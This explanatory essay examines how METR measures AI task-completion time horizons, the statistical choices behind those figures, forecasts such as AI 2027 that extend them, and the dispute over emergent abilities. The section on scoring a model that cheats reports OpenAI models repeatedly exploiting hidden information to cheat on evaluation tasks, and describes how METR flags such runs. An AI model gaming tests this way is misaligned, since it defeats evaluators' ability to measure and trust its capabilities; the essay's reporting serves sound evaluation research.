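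Barry first tried treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%. Some horizons remained above eight hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't fully explain the long horizons.

Barry's second remedy was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". The noise in the human times can't be removed directly, so he added more in increasing amounts, creating 200 altered datasets at each level, and measured how the horizon changed. He then extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. For Opus 4.6, his result implies that doubling the noise multiplies the horizon by about 1.57 on average. Removing the noise therefore means dividing 11 hours 59 minutes by 1.57, which gives 7 hours 38 minutes.

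The extrapolation is unreliable, because doubling the noise had no effect on some of the simulated datasets and raised the horizon by 150% on others. Barry says he can't rule out any correction between zero and 60%.

The table collects the results for Opus 4.6. Values marked "about" come from Barry's percentages and are approximate.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Before the error was fixed | At most about 15 h | Lower than after the fix |
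| After the fix | 11 h 59 min | About 1 h 10 min |
| Alternative curves | Down to about 8 h | Up to about twice as long |
| Logistic curve with a shared slope | About 8 h 20 min | About 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | About 50 min |
| Human times capped at 8 hours | About 10–11 h | Little change |
| Corrected for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

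Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the estimate inside the confidence interval. This is true of each change on its own, but combined changes bring the estimate closer to the interval's lower limit of 5.3 hours. Two other curves, fitted to the private tasks and corrected for noise, give estimates slightly below that limit, at 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 13 minutes. These lower estimates would also have wide intervals, because the task suite would be just as small. Barry thinks the selection of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty than anything in the table.

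Almost every change in the table lowers the 50% horizon, but reversing some of METR's other choices would raise it. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time-horizon paper, listed several in a January 2026 note for METR. METR ignores failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. If it instead treated a failure after five hours as evidence that the task takes more than five hours, the human times would increase, and so would the horizons. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would lengthen the human times by about 25%. On the other hand, timing top engineers would shorten them, because top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired.

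ErnestScribbler (2026) quantified the first of these in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis for which an AI wrote practically all the code. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. So the true horizon of Opus 4.6 could well be below 12 hours, but the case for a lower figure is weaker than it appears from the table alone.

### Scoring a model that cheats

The treatment of cheating can matter far more than the choice of curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes its estimates, explains how it deals with the problem. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. METR found an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly using hidden information to cheat, according to Business Standard's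 *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The post's third figure, 71 hours, must by elimination come from discarding those runs. The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, whereas the horizons from reasonable curves for Opus 4.6 differ by a factor of about 1.5.

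METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. The 270-hour estimate is nine times as long as the longest task the suite could contain, so it mostly reflects the assumed shape of the curve. The 71-hour estimate is also far above 16 hours, the limit beyond which METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements are unreliable. The 11.3-hour estimate is below that limit, but it isn't a safe upper bound, because the model might be able to do much longer tasks if its developer found a way to stop it cheating.

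### Too few long tasks

Critics had objected to the size of the suite before Opus 4.6 was released. In *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025), Goel pointed out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length. Goel thought it reckless to draw conclusions about AI timelines, or about China's position relative to America's, from 14 tasks. Goel also noted that METR had made the topic of each task public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to.

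METR's researchers mostly accept the first point. One of the original paper's authors replied to another critic, who had contributed tasks to the suite, in the comments on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. The reply said the team had made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars. Good tasks are expensive to write, and paying people to attempt them costs even more.

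METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite in January from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks. By February, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the strongest models had nearly saturated the larger suite, meaning that too few tasks were still hard enough to separate them.

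*You're gonna need a bigger boat* makes a related complaint about the width of the intervals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, was clearly more capable than GPT-4, from March 2023, yet their intervals overlap substantially. But overlapping intervals are weaker evidence that two models are equally capable than they seem. Kwa explains that models tend to do well and badly on the same tasks, so some of the error cancels when comparing two of them. He still advises against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, and he says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

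Kwa's main defence is that the paper set out to measure a trend, and the trend covers horizons from seconds to hours. An error that changes all human times by the same factor would not affect how long horizons take to double. If every task really took half as long as METR thinks, for example, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same.

Two independent reanalyses support him. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The estimates for some models with horizons of two to 15 minutes fell outside METR's confidence intervals,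 but those for the strongest models hardly changed. They do not dispute the exponential growth, and note that their method could not have built in that pattern because it never uses the models' release dates.

An error that grows with task length is more dangerous, and it's a realistic worry because so many of the long tasks have guessed times. Suppose METR's figures show horizons growing from one hour to 16 hours, which is four doublings. If METR judged the short tasks correctly but overestimated the long ones by a factor of two, horizons really grew from one hour to eight. That is three doublings in the same period, so each took a third longer than METR's figures imply. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that such an error could mislead METR about how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler raised a similar possibility, that METR gave its harder tasks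 to stronger people, and asked METR for the data needed to test it.

So the multi-year trend is much better supported than the horizon of any one model, but a change over a few months is not. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the jump to Opus 4.6 was a real acceleration or a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR had stressed at the time that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

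### What the hours mean

Other objections would apply even if METR had measured every time horizon exactly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI progress, admired the care METR had put into its tasks but thought the study rested on a flawed premise. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he objected to measuring difficulty by human time and to rating a model by the tasks it gets right only half the time.

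The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and a model's chance of completing any one of them may be much higher or lower. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user could rely on it for the first group if they knew which tasks those were, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

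Kwa agrees that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter work, because some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. He estimates that METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length to report a 99% horizon instead, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% and every model would have a horizon of zero. The data are most informative at 50%, which is a sound statistical reason to use that threshold, but an employer may care about a higher one.

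The time a task takes a person is a better guide to its difficulty for AI in METR's suite than in some other kinds of work. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in METR's suite, but that they are 40 to 100 times shorter when models have to use a computer by looking at the screen. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance programming job and its models' success rate, although the price should roughly track the hours involved.

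Even within METR's suite, equal steps on the chart don't represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also estimated each model's general ability from all its results, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may be a good measure of ability, but we shouldn't take its labels in hours and minutes too literally.

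*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, by Gregory Lewis, argues that benchmark results can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, because a small gain in score could be a huge gain in real capability or a trivial one. If he is right, no choice of curve will fix the problem. Measuring tasks by how long they take people is an attempt to supply the missing scale, and its success depends on whether the tasks resemble the work people care about.

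In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. Much of his evidence comes from METR's own paper. A program scores every task, so the benchmark leaves out many tasks that need judgment. No task involves other agents, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. He also accuses METR of basing its estimates of how long tasks take humans on a small, biased sample of its peers.

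The complaint about the sample is the weaker one. If METR's contractors are unusually fast, the human times are too short and the horizons understate what the models can do. METR suspects instead that its contractors are slow, because they lack the background knowledge of someone who does the work every day. In that case, the horizons overstate what the models can do. A consistent bias in either direction would not change the trend.

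Figures that AI companies have released about their own work lend support to the complaint about realism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts the 50% horizon on this work at very roughly two to four hours. Success rates by type of task ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

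The gap is wider at an 80% success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that AI reaches that rate on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. On METR's suite, the figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was four hours in early 2026, 15 times the OpenAI figure and 27 times the Google one. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and Naam adjusted OpenAI's success rates upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Employees also know their company's code, so they would do the same work faster than METR's contractors. Naam cites estimates that this alone could account for a tenfold difference.

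Naam calls the charts wrong, but he allows that they may be right about the benchmark. METR already warns on its page that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. The company figures are evidence against reading the horizon that way, but they don't show that METR miscalculated.

### A new suite in November 2026

METR responded to the shortage of long tasks and the lack of realism with an update on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and becoming harder to measure. The task suite now includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review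 report. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgment than on coding.

In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been wary of claims about rapid AI progress, welcomed the change and was not surprised by the results.

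A month before the update, Nguyen and Fithian had warned that difficulty might not rise with human time as steadily for longer tasks as it does in the old suite. If tasks between 30 and 100 hours were about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could let a model complete tasks across that whole range and look like a breakthrough. Open-ended tasks also need human judges. METR's own staff decided which evaluations were useful, and other experts might have been more generous or harsher, so the new suite adds an analysis choice that automatic scoring had avoided.

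## Extending the time-horizon trend into forecasts

Forecasters use METR's chart to estimate when AI will complete tasks that take a person a month or a year. They start from a current time horizon, assume a rate of growth and extend the line. Choices that hardly affect the line's fit to past data can move the forecast dates by years.

### When to start the trend

In January 2026, METR published three doubling times for the 50% horizon: 196.5 days for the series since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. If the doubling time is d days, a horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t days. The table applies each doubling time to a 12-hour horizon, roughly METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

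| Start of trend | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 43 hours | 158 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 83 hours | 574 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 209 hours | 3,626 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 158 hours is about a month's work and 3,626 hours is about a year and nine months.

The trend's start date affects the forecast more than sampling error does. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives a time horizon of 278 to 1,358 hours after two years. The start date also matters more than most of the choices that affect a single model's horizon. For example, correcting for noisy human times cuts the estimate for Opus 4.6 by more than a third, but delays a forecast by only 58 days at the fastest rate and 128 days at the slowest.

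The choice of tasks also affects the trend. On METR's old task suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165.3 days. At that rate, a 12-hour time horizon would grow to 256 hours in two years instead of 574. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

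There is a case for each start date. The full series has the most history, but its earliest points, for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, come from the old suite. The series since 2024 best reflects current training methods, but it is short and METR gives no confidence interval for it. Estimates from short periods can be unstable. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer run. METR's January figure for 2024 onwards is much shorter than his for either year. It uses the new tasks and includes models released after he wrote.

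Cotra had to choose a growth rate to forecast the time horizon at the end of 2026. In mid-January, the best measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster. At the rate since 2024 on METR's old tasks, one doubling every 108.9 days, five hours would have become about 51 in a year. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

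Her mistake was a common one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, AI experts and the public all expected slower progress than occurred, and so did Todd when he extended past trends. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. That record is a reason not to default to the longest series, but it doesn't show that the fastest rate will last.

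### Four curves through the same data

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, but the true path might curve upwards or level off. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, tested four possible shapes for this path using a method from educational testing.

The method gives each AI model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and estimates how sharply each task separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but it varies a lot among tasks of the same length. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long.

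The analyst then fitted four curves to the growth of ability over time. In the linear version, ability rises by the same amount each year, so the horizon grows exponentially, doubling about every 4.3 months. In the quadratic version, growth in ability accelerates. The power-law version allows growth to speed up or slow down, and speeding up fit the data better. In the saturating version, ability levels off.

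Two statistics compare how well the curves fit. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability of a pass and the result, counted as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Perfect predictions score 0, and guessing 50% every time scores 0.25. All four curves scored about 0.067. ELPD-LOO measures how well a curve predicts results left out of the fit, by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave them. The four totals differed by at most about six points, which the analyst treats as an equally good fit.

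The scores may be so close partly because they don't test forecasting directly. The method lets each AI model's ability fall above or below the curve, so given a model's results on most tasks, it can predict the rest well whatever the curve's shape. A harder test would be to withhold all the newest models' results and try to predict them, but the data include so few models that even this might be inconclusive.

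The table shows when each curve reaches a 50% success rate on tasks of two lengths. The longer length, 125 years, is a threshold for AI that can automate coding, and is associated with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Curve | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks | 95% range for 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
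| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | None given |

The linear and quadratic curves forecast dates ten months apart for one-month tasks and 31 months apart for 125-year tasks. METR's Thomas Kwa noted in the comments that older data go back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When the analyst added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well, though none followed a visible kink in the early data.

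The reanalysis also included a claim that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, which held up less well. The claim depends on how an 80% horizon is defined. A "typical" horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty. A "marginal" horizon is the length at which it passes 80% of tasks picked at random. For example, a model might have an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty at a given length. If half the tasks of that length are easier, giving it a 95% chance, and half are harder by the same amount on the logistic scale, giving it a 47% chance, it passes only 71% overall, so its marginal horizon must be shorter than its typical one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gave a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR had reported 15 minutes.

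Kwa replied that METR's figures are already closer to marginal horizons. METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length, easy and hard, so the spread in difficulty makes the curve shallower and shortens the 80% horizon. The analyst withdrew the claim that METR reports typical horizons but also doubted that its figures were marginal.

Alex Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's sensitivity analysis, agreed that the marginal horizon is the right one to estimate. But his Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while the reanalysis gave horizons a tenth as long. He suspected the difference came from tasks whose human times were guesses, because the reanalysis counts errors in those guesses as real differences in difficulty, which exaggerates the spread and shortens the marginal horizon. The analyst who did the reanalysis accepted this was plausible, and thought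 current estimates of 80% horizons depend heavily on prior assumptions. The tenfold correction is therefore much less secure than the finding about the curves.

Even a tenfold correction would affect forecasts less than its size suggests. Switching from typical to marginal horizons delays the forecast date for 80% success on 125-year tasks by 20 months on the linear curve and 10 months on the quadratic. With typical horizons, using the linear curve instead of the quadratic delays that date by 34 months.

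### How AI 2027 turned a trend into a date

The best-known forecast to use METR's trend is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. One of its supporting models estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The group later explained and defended the model in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). The simpler of its two methods worked like this:

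1. Start with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Choose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose ten years, partly to allow for the limits of METR's tasks. Another chose a month and a half.
3. Choose how the horizon grows, starting with a doubling time of about 4.5 months. Most simulations were split about evenly between exponential growth and a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. About 10% had slowing growth.
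4. Speed up progress as AI helps with research, then add a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with randomly drawn values and collect the dates.

With Lifland's settings, the median date was August 2027.

Using a superexponential curve roughly halves the forecast wait, even before AI speeds up research. At 2,000 working hours a year, a time horizon must double about 16.3 times to grow from 15 minutes to ten years, which takes 73 months at 4.5 months per doubling. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) / (1 − 0.9), or 37 months.

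*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) makes this curve one of its main targets. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, showed that the doublings can never take more than 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

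The date depends far more on the 10% figure than on the starting horizon. The horizon becomes infinite after 56 months at 8% and after 30 months at 15%. Yet the original model fixed the figure at 10% in every superexponential simulation.

The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. It argued that the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so a much weaker starting model belongs further back on the same curve. This answers the nanosecond example well. It also means the horizon and the doubling time are linked, although the code let users change one without the other.

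The group's main argument for faster-than-exponential growth starts from the fact that the time horizon measures AI against people. An AI that could do every task people can do, at any length and with the required success rate, would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with finite resources, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. METR's researchers had made the same argument in their original paper.

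titotal found an infinite horizon implausible, since it seems to require tasks that would take a person forever. This objection is weaker if the horizon only means keeping up with people at every length. But the argument doesn't show when growth should start to accelerate, and a forecast for the next few years depends on that. Lifland's own intuition was that the effect becomes substantial for tasks lasting weeks to months. He estimated how much easier long doublings are than short ones before checking what his answers implied for the model. They implied a reduction of about 7% per doubling between hours and weeks, and about 30% between weeks and years.

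Past data can't settle the question either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's results, the superexponential curve without the research speed-up and a different one. Each had three adjustable parameters and they fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal also drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to about ten years away to never. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and agreed that many curves fit.

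### Errors in the model and the chart

Some of titotal's objections exposed errors. The model was supposed to start with AI making research 1.1 times as fast and end with a superhuman coder making it 8.5 times as fast. When the code was run backwards, it gave about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI was slowing research down. Lifland had meant to interpolate between the gains over normal speed, 0.1 and 7.5, but the code interpolated between the full multipliers. As a result, research halfway through was 3.06 times as fast instead of 1.87.

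Fixing this error alone delayed the median date by nine months. Fixes suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few of the group's own, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500. It reasonably argued that 30% still made 2027 a serious possibility, but a correction of more than two years is large for a forecast whose original median was little more than two years away.

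titotal also objected to the chart that the group had used to present its forecast. Its curve didn't come from the model. The caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%, and the code behind the chart had a further error that made the curve steeper in 2025 than the group intended. The chart also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fitted the curve poorly. The group's explanation was that their horizons were too short to be meaningful, although it kept GPT-3.5 at eight seconds.

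The group apologised for the error but argued that the chart had understated its case. The model's central path was lower than the published curve in 2025, so it would have matched early results better. This makes deliberate distortion less likely, though the missing points did make the curve look better. In August 2025, tdo (2025) posted METR's 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, and another user pointed out that the chart's curve reached four hours by the end of that year.

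The group's own interpretation of GPT-5's result depended on the start date. Using a horizon of 26 minutes, it calculated a doubling time of about seven months from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but only four months from the publication of its model on 1 April. The four-month figure is wrong because the group counted 3.2 months between 1 April and GPT-5's release on 7 August. The gap is 4.2 months, which gives a doubling time of about 5.3 months.

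Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought much of the dispute was about how closely a forecasting model has to match the past. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, he welcomed the challenge but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match. His objection has some merit, since a trend can change. But titotal found the research speed-up error because the model matched the past poorly, and the group admits it would have caught the error itself if it had run the model backwards before publication.

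Later versions moved the forecast dates both earlier and later. An update made public in June 2025 gave medians of 2029 and 2030 and began to account for uncertainty about how quickly doublings get easier. By December, the group had lengthened its estimate of the current doubling time to between 5.5 and six months. It was also preparing a new model in which each doubling takes about 8% less effort than the last. The new model's simulations start in 2012 so that users can compare them with history.

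In November 2026, after METR reported on progress inside Anthropic, the AI Futures Project updated its timelines again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi describes a general move towards shorter timelines and thinks the direction is right. He disagrees with the AI Futures Project, however, putting the chance of a superintelligence that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. That milestone is more demanding than a superhuman coder, so the group's dates had become much earlier.

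### Forecasts against company records

That same month, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* argued that company records contradict these extrapolations. From those records, Naam derived 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. OpenAI had published success rates for its internal research tasks in September and November, and Google had published similar figures for one period.

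Naam compares the OpenAI and Google horizons with extrapolations of METR's 80% horizon. One extrapolation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and assumes that the horizon doubles with every five extra points. It gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the figure it is compared with, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times the figure. Naam also criticises a chart by Todd that puts the current horizon at 30 to 40 hours, and finds that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

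The company figures and METR's horizons measure different things. The highest estimate Naam cites is that employees are ten times faster than METR's contractors. If that is right, the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps shrink to about threefold and fourfold, but the AI 2027 gap is still more than tenfold.

METR also removes faulty tasks from its suite, while employees sometimes make ambiguous or impossible requests. If one request in ten is impossible, a model must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. At Opus 4.6's slope of about 0.6, the impossible requests shorten the 80% horizon by about two-thirds, but the 50% horizon by only about 30%. The size of Naam's adjustment for such requests is uncertain and has a large effect on the answer.

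A comparison at 50% is therefore safer. OpenAI's very rough estimate of two to four hours is a sixth to a third of METR's figure for Opus 4.6. The employees' familiarity with the work could explain that gap by itself, but OpenAI's October models were probably stronger than Opus 4.6, so the true gap is probably larger.

The AI Futures Project had expected such a gap, as Naam acknowledges, and Lifland set his ten-year target partly to allow for it. A constant gap would also only delay the predicted outcome. Growing 33-fold takes about five doublings, which is 15 months at METR's fastest rate and 2.7 years at its slowest. Todd's finding that most forecasts were too slow came out four weeks before Naam's essay and doesn't directly rebut it, since a forecast can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still overestimate what AI does at work.

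Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied. If that continued, the forecasts would be wrong about the rate of progress as well as the level. But four months is short, and employees may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down the success rate even if the models were advancing quickly. OpenAI could test for this effect by giving each new model the same set of past requests.

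## Sudden jumps and collapses in test scores: two disputes over scoring

Many benchmarks use pass-or-fail scoring, as METR does, which can make a steady change in a model look sudden. This scoring played a part in two well-known disputes, one about abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as language models grew, and one about reasoning models whose scores collapsed on harder puzzles.

### Abilities that appear at a certain size

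*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a chart of scores against model size, the line for such an ability stays flat near the level of random guessing, then rises sharply.

One of their examples was a set of arithmetic problems such as adding three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Google's LaMDA models did the same until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

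Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and that further growth might bring more of them. They also showed that scores can stay flat as models grow and then rise at a larger size. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance because it was larger, without the architectural change that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

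The claim mattered for safety because a dangerous skill might appear with as little warning as a useful one.

### How scoring can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued instead that the models were improving smoothly and that the researchers' choice of metric had created the jumps.

Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if all ten are right, so the expected score is p¹⁰. Partial-credit scoring could count the wrong tokens, which number 10 × (1 − p) on average. The table applies both methods to four imaginary models whose per-token accuracy rises in steps of 15 percentage points.

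| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 10.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |

The models improve in equal steps under partial credit, but under exact match the first two look incapable and the score jumps from about 11% to 60% at the last step. A short test exaggerates the effect, since on 100 questions the weakest model has a 91% chance of scoring exactly zero even though it gets half its tokens right.

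Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could make gradual gains look sudden. They thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice grading can also produce sudden jumps, since a model earns the point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. On a question with two options, raising that probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from zero to one.

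### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

They tested this explanation by asking four GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answers were four or five digits long, exact-match scores jumped with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of additions, deletions and substitutions needed to reach the right answer, and scores improved smoothly. When they generated more test questions, even the small models beat chance on exact match.

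They next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. They reasoned that if the jumps came from the models, they should appear under every reasonable metric. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any jumps. Exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed by hand. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench results use those two metrics.

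Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct check on LaMDA, whose outputs were available. Its jumps under multiple-choice grading disappeared under the Brier score, which changes smoothly with the probabilities a model assigns to the answers. They could not rescore the answers of many other models because those models were private.

They also pointed out that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, some jumps might appear by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their own figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and ten families) multiply to 88,000, an error that doesn't affect the argument.

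Finally, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained networks of different sizes to compress photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply. Networks that read handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they were scored on getting every character in a set right. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics caused every published jump.

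### What the reanalysis left standing

The reanalysis won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Schaeffer's page on the paper. It concludes that some of the claimed emergent abilities look like mirages, but that language models may still have real ones. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are Mirage* went further, suggesting that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models.

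That doesn't follow, because all-or-nothing success is often what matters in practice. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Similarly, suppose an agent working on a long task has a fixed chance of making a mistake that ruins the task in each minute of work, counted as the time a human would need. Cutting that chance from 0.2% to 0.1% doubles the agent's 50% time horizon, from 5.8 hours to 11.5. This tiny change per minute matters a lot to an employer, or to someone trying to stop the agent from doing harm. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also treats the dispute as partly about what counts as mastering a task. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people want from the model.

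So the reanalysis weakens the claim that the jumps are unpredictable more than it weakens the claim that they are sharp. Someone who had measured per-token accuracy in the first three models in the table could have forecast the fourth model's exact-match score, if the trend held. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend smooth metrics for forecasting, or very large tests if the metric must be all-or-nothing.

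Forecasting is harder on real benchmarks. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues had measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the correct answer. The loss fell even among small models whose scores were still near chance, but it didn't show at what size the scores would jump. One likely reason is that a model can give the correct answer more probability while still rating a wrong answer as more likely.

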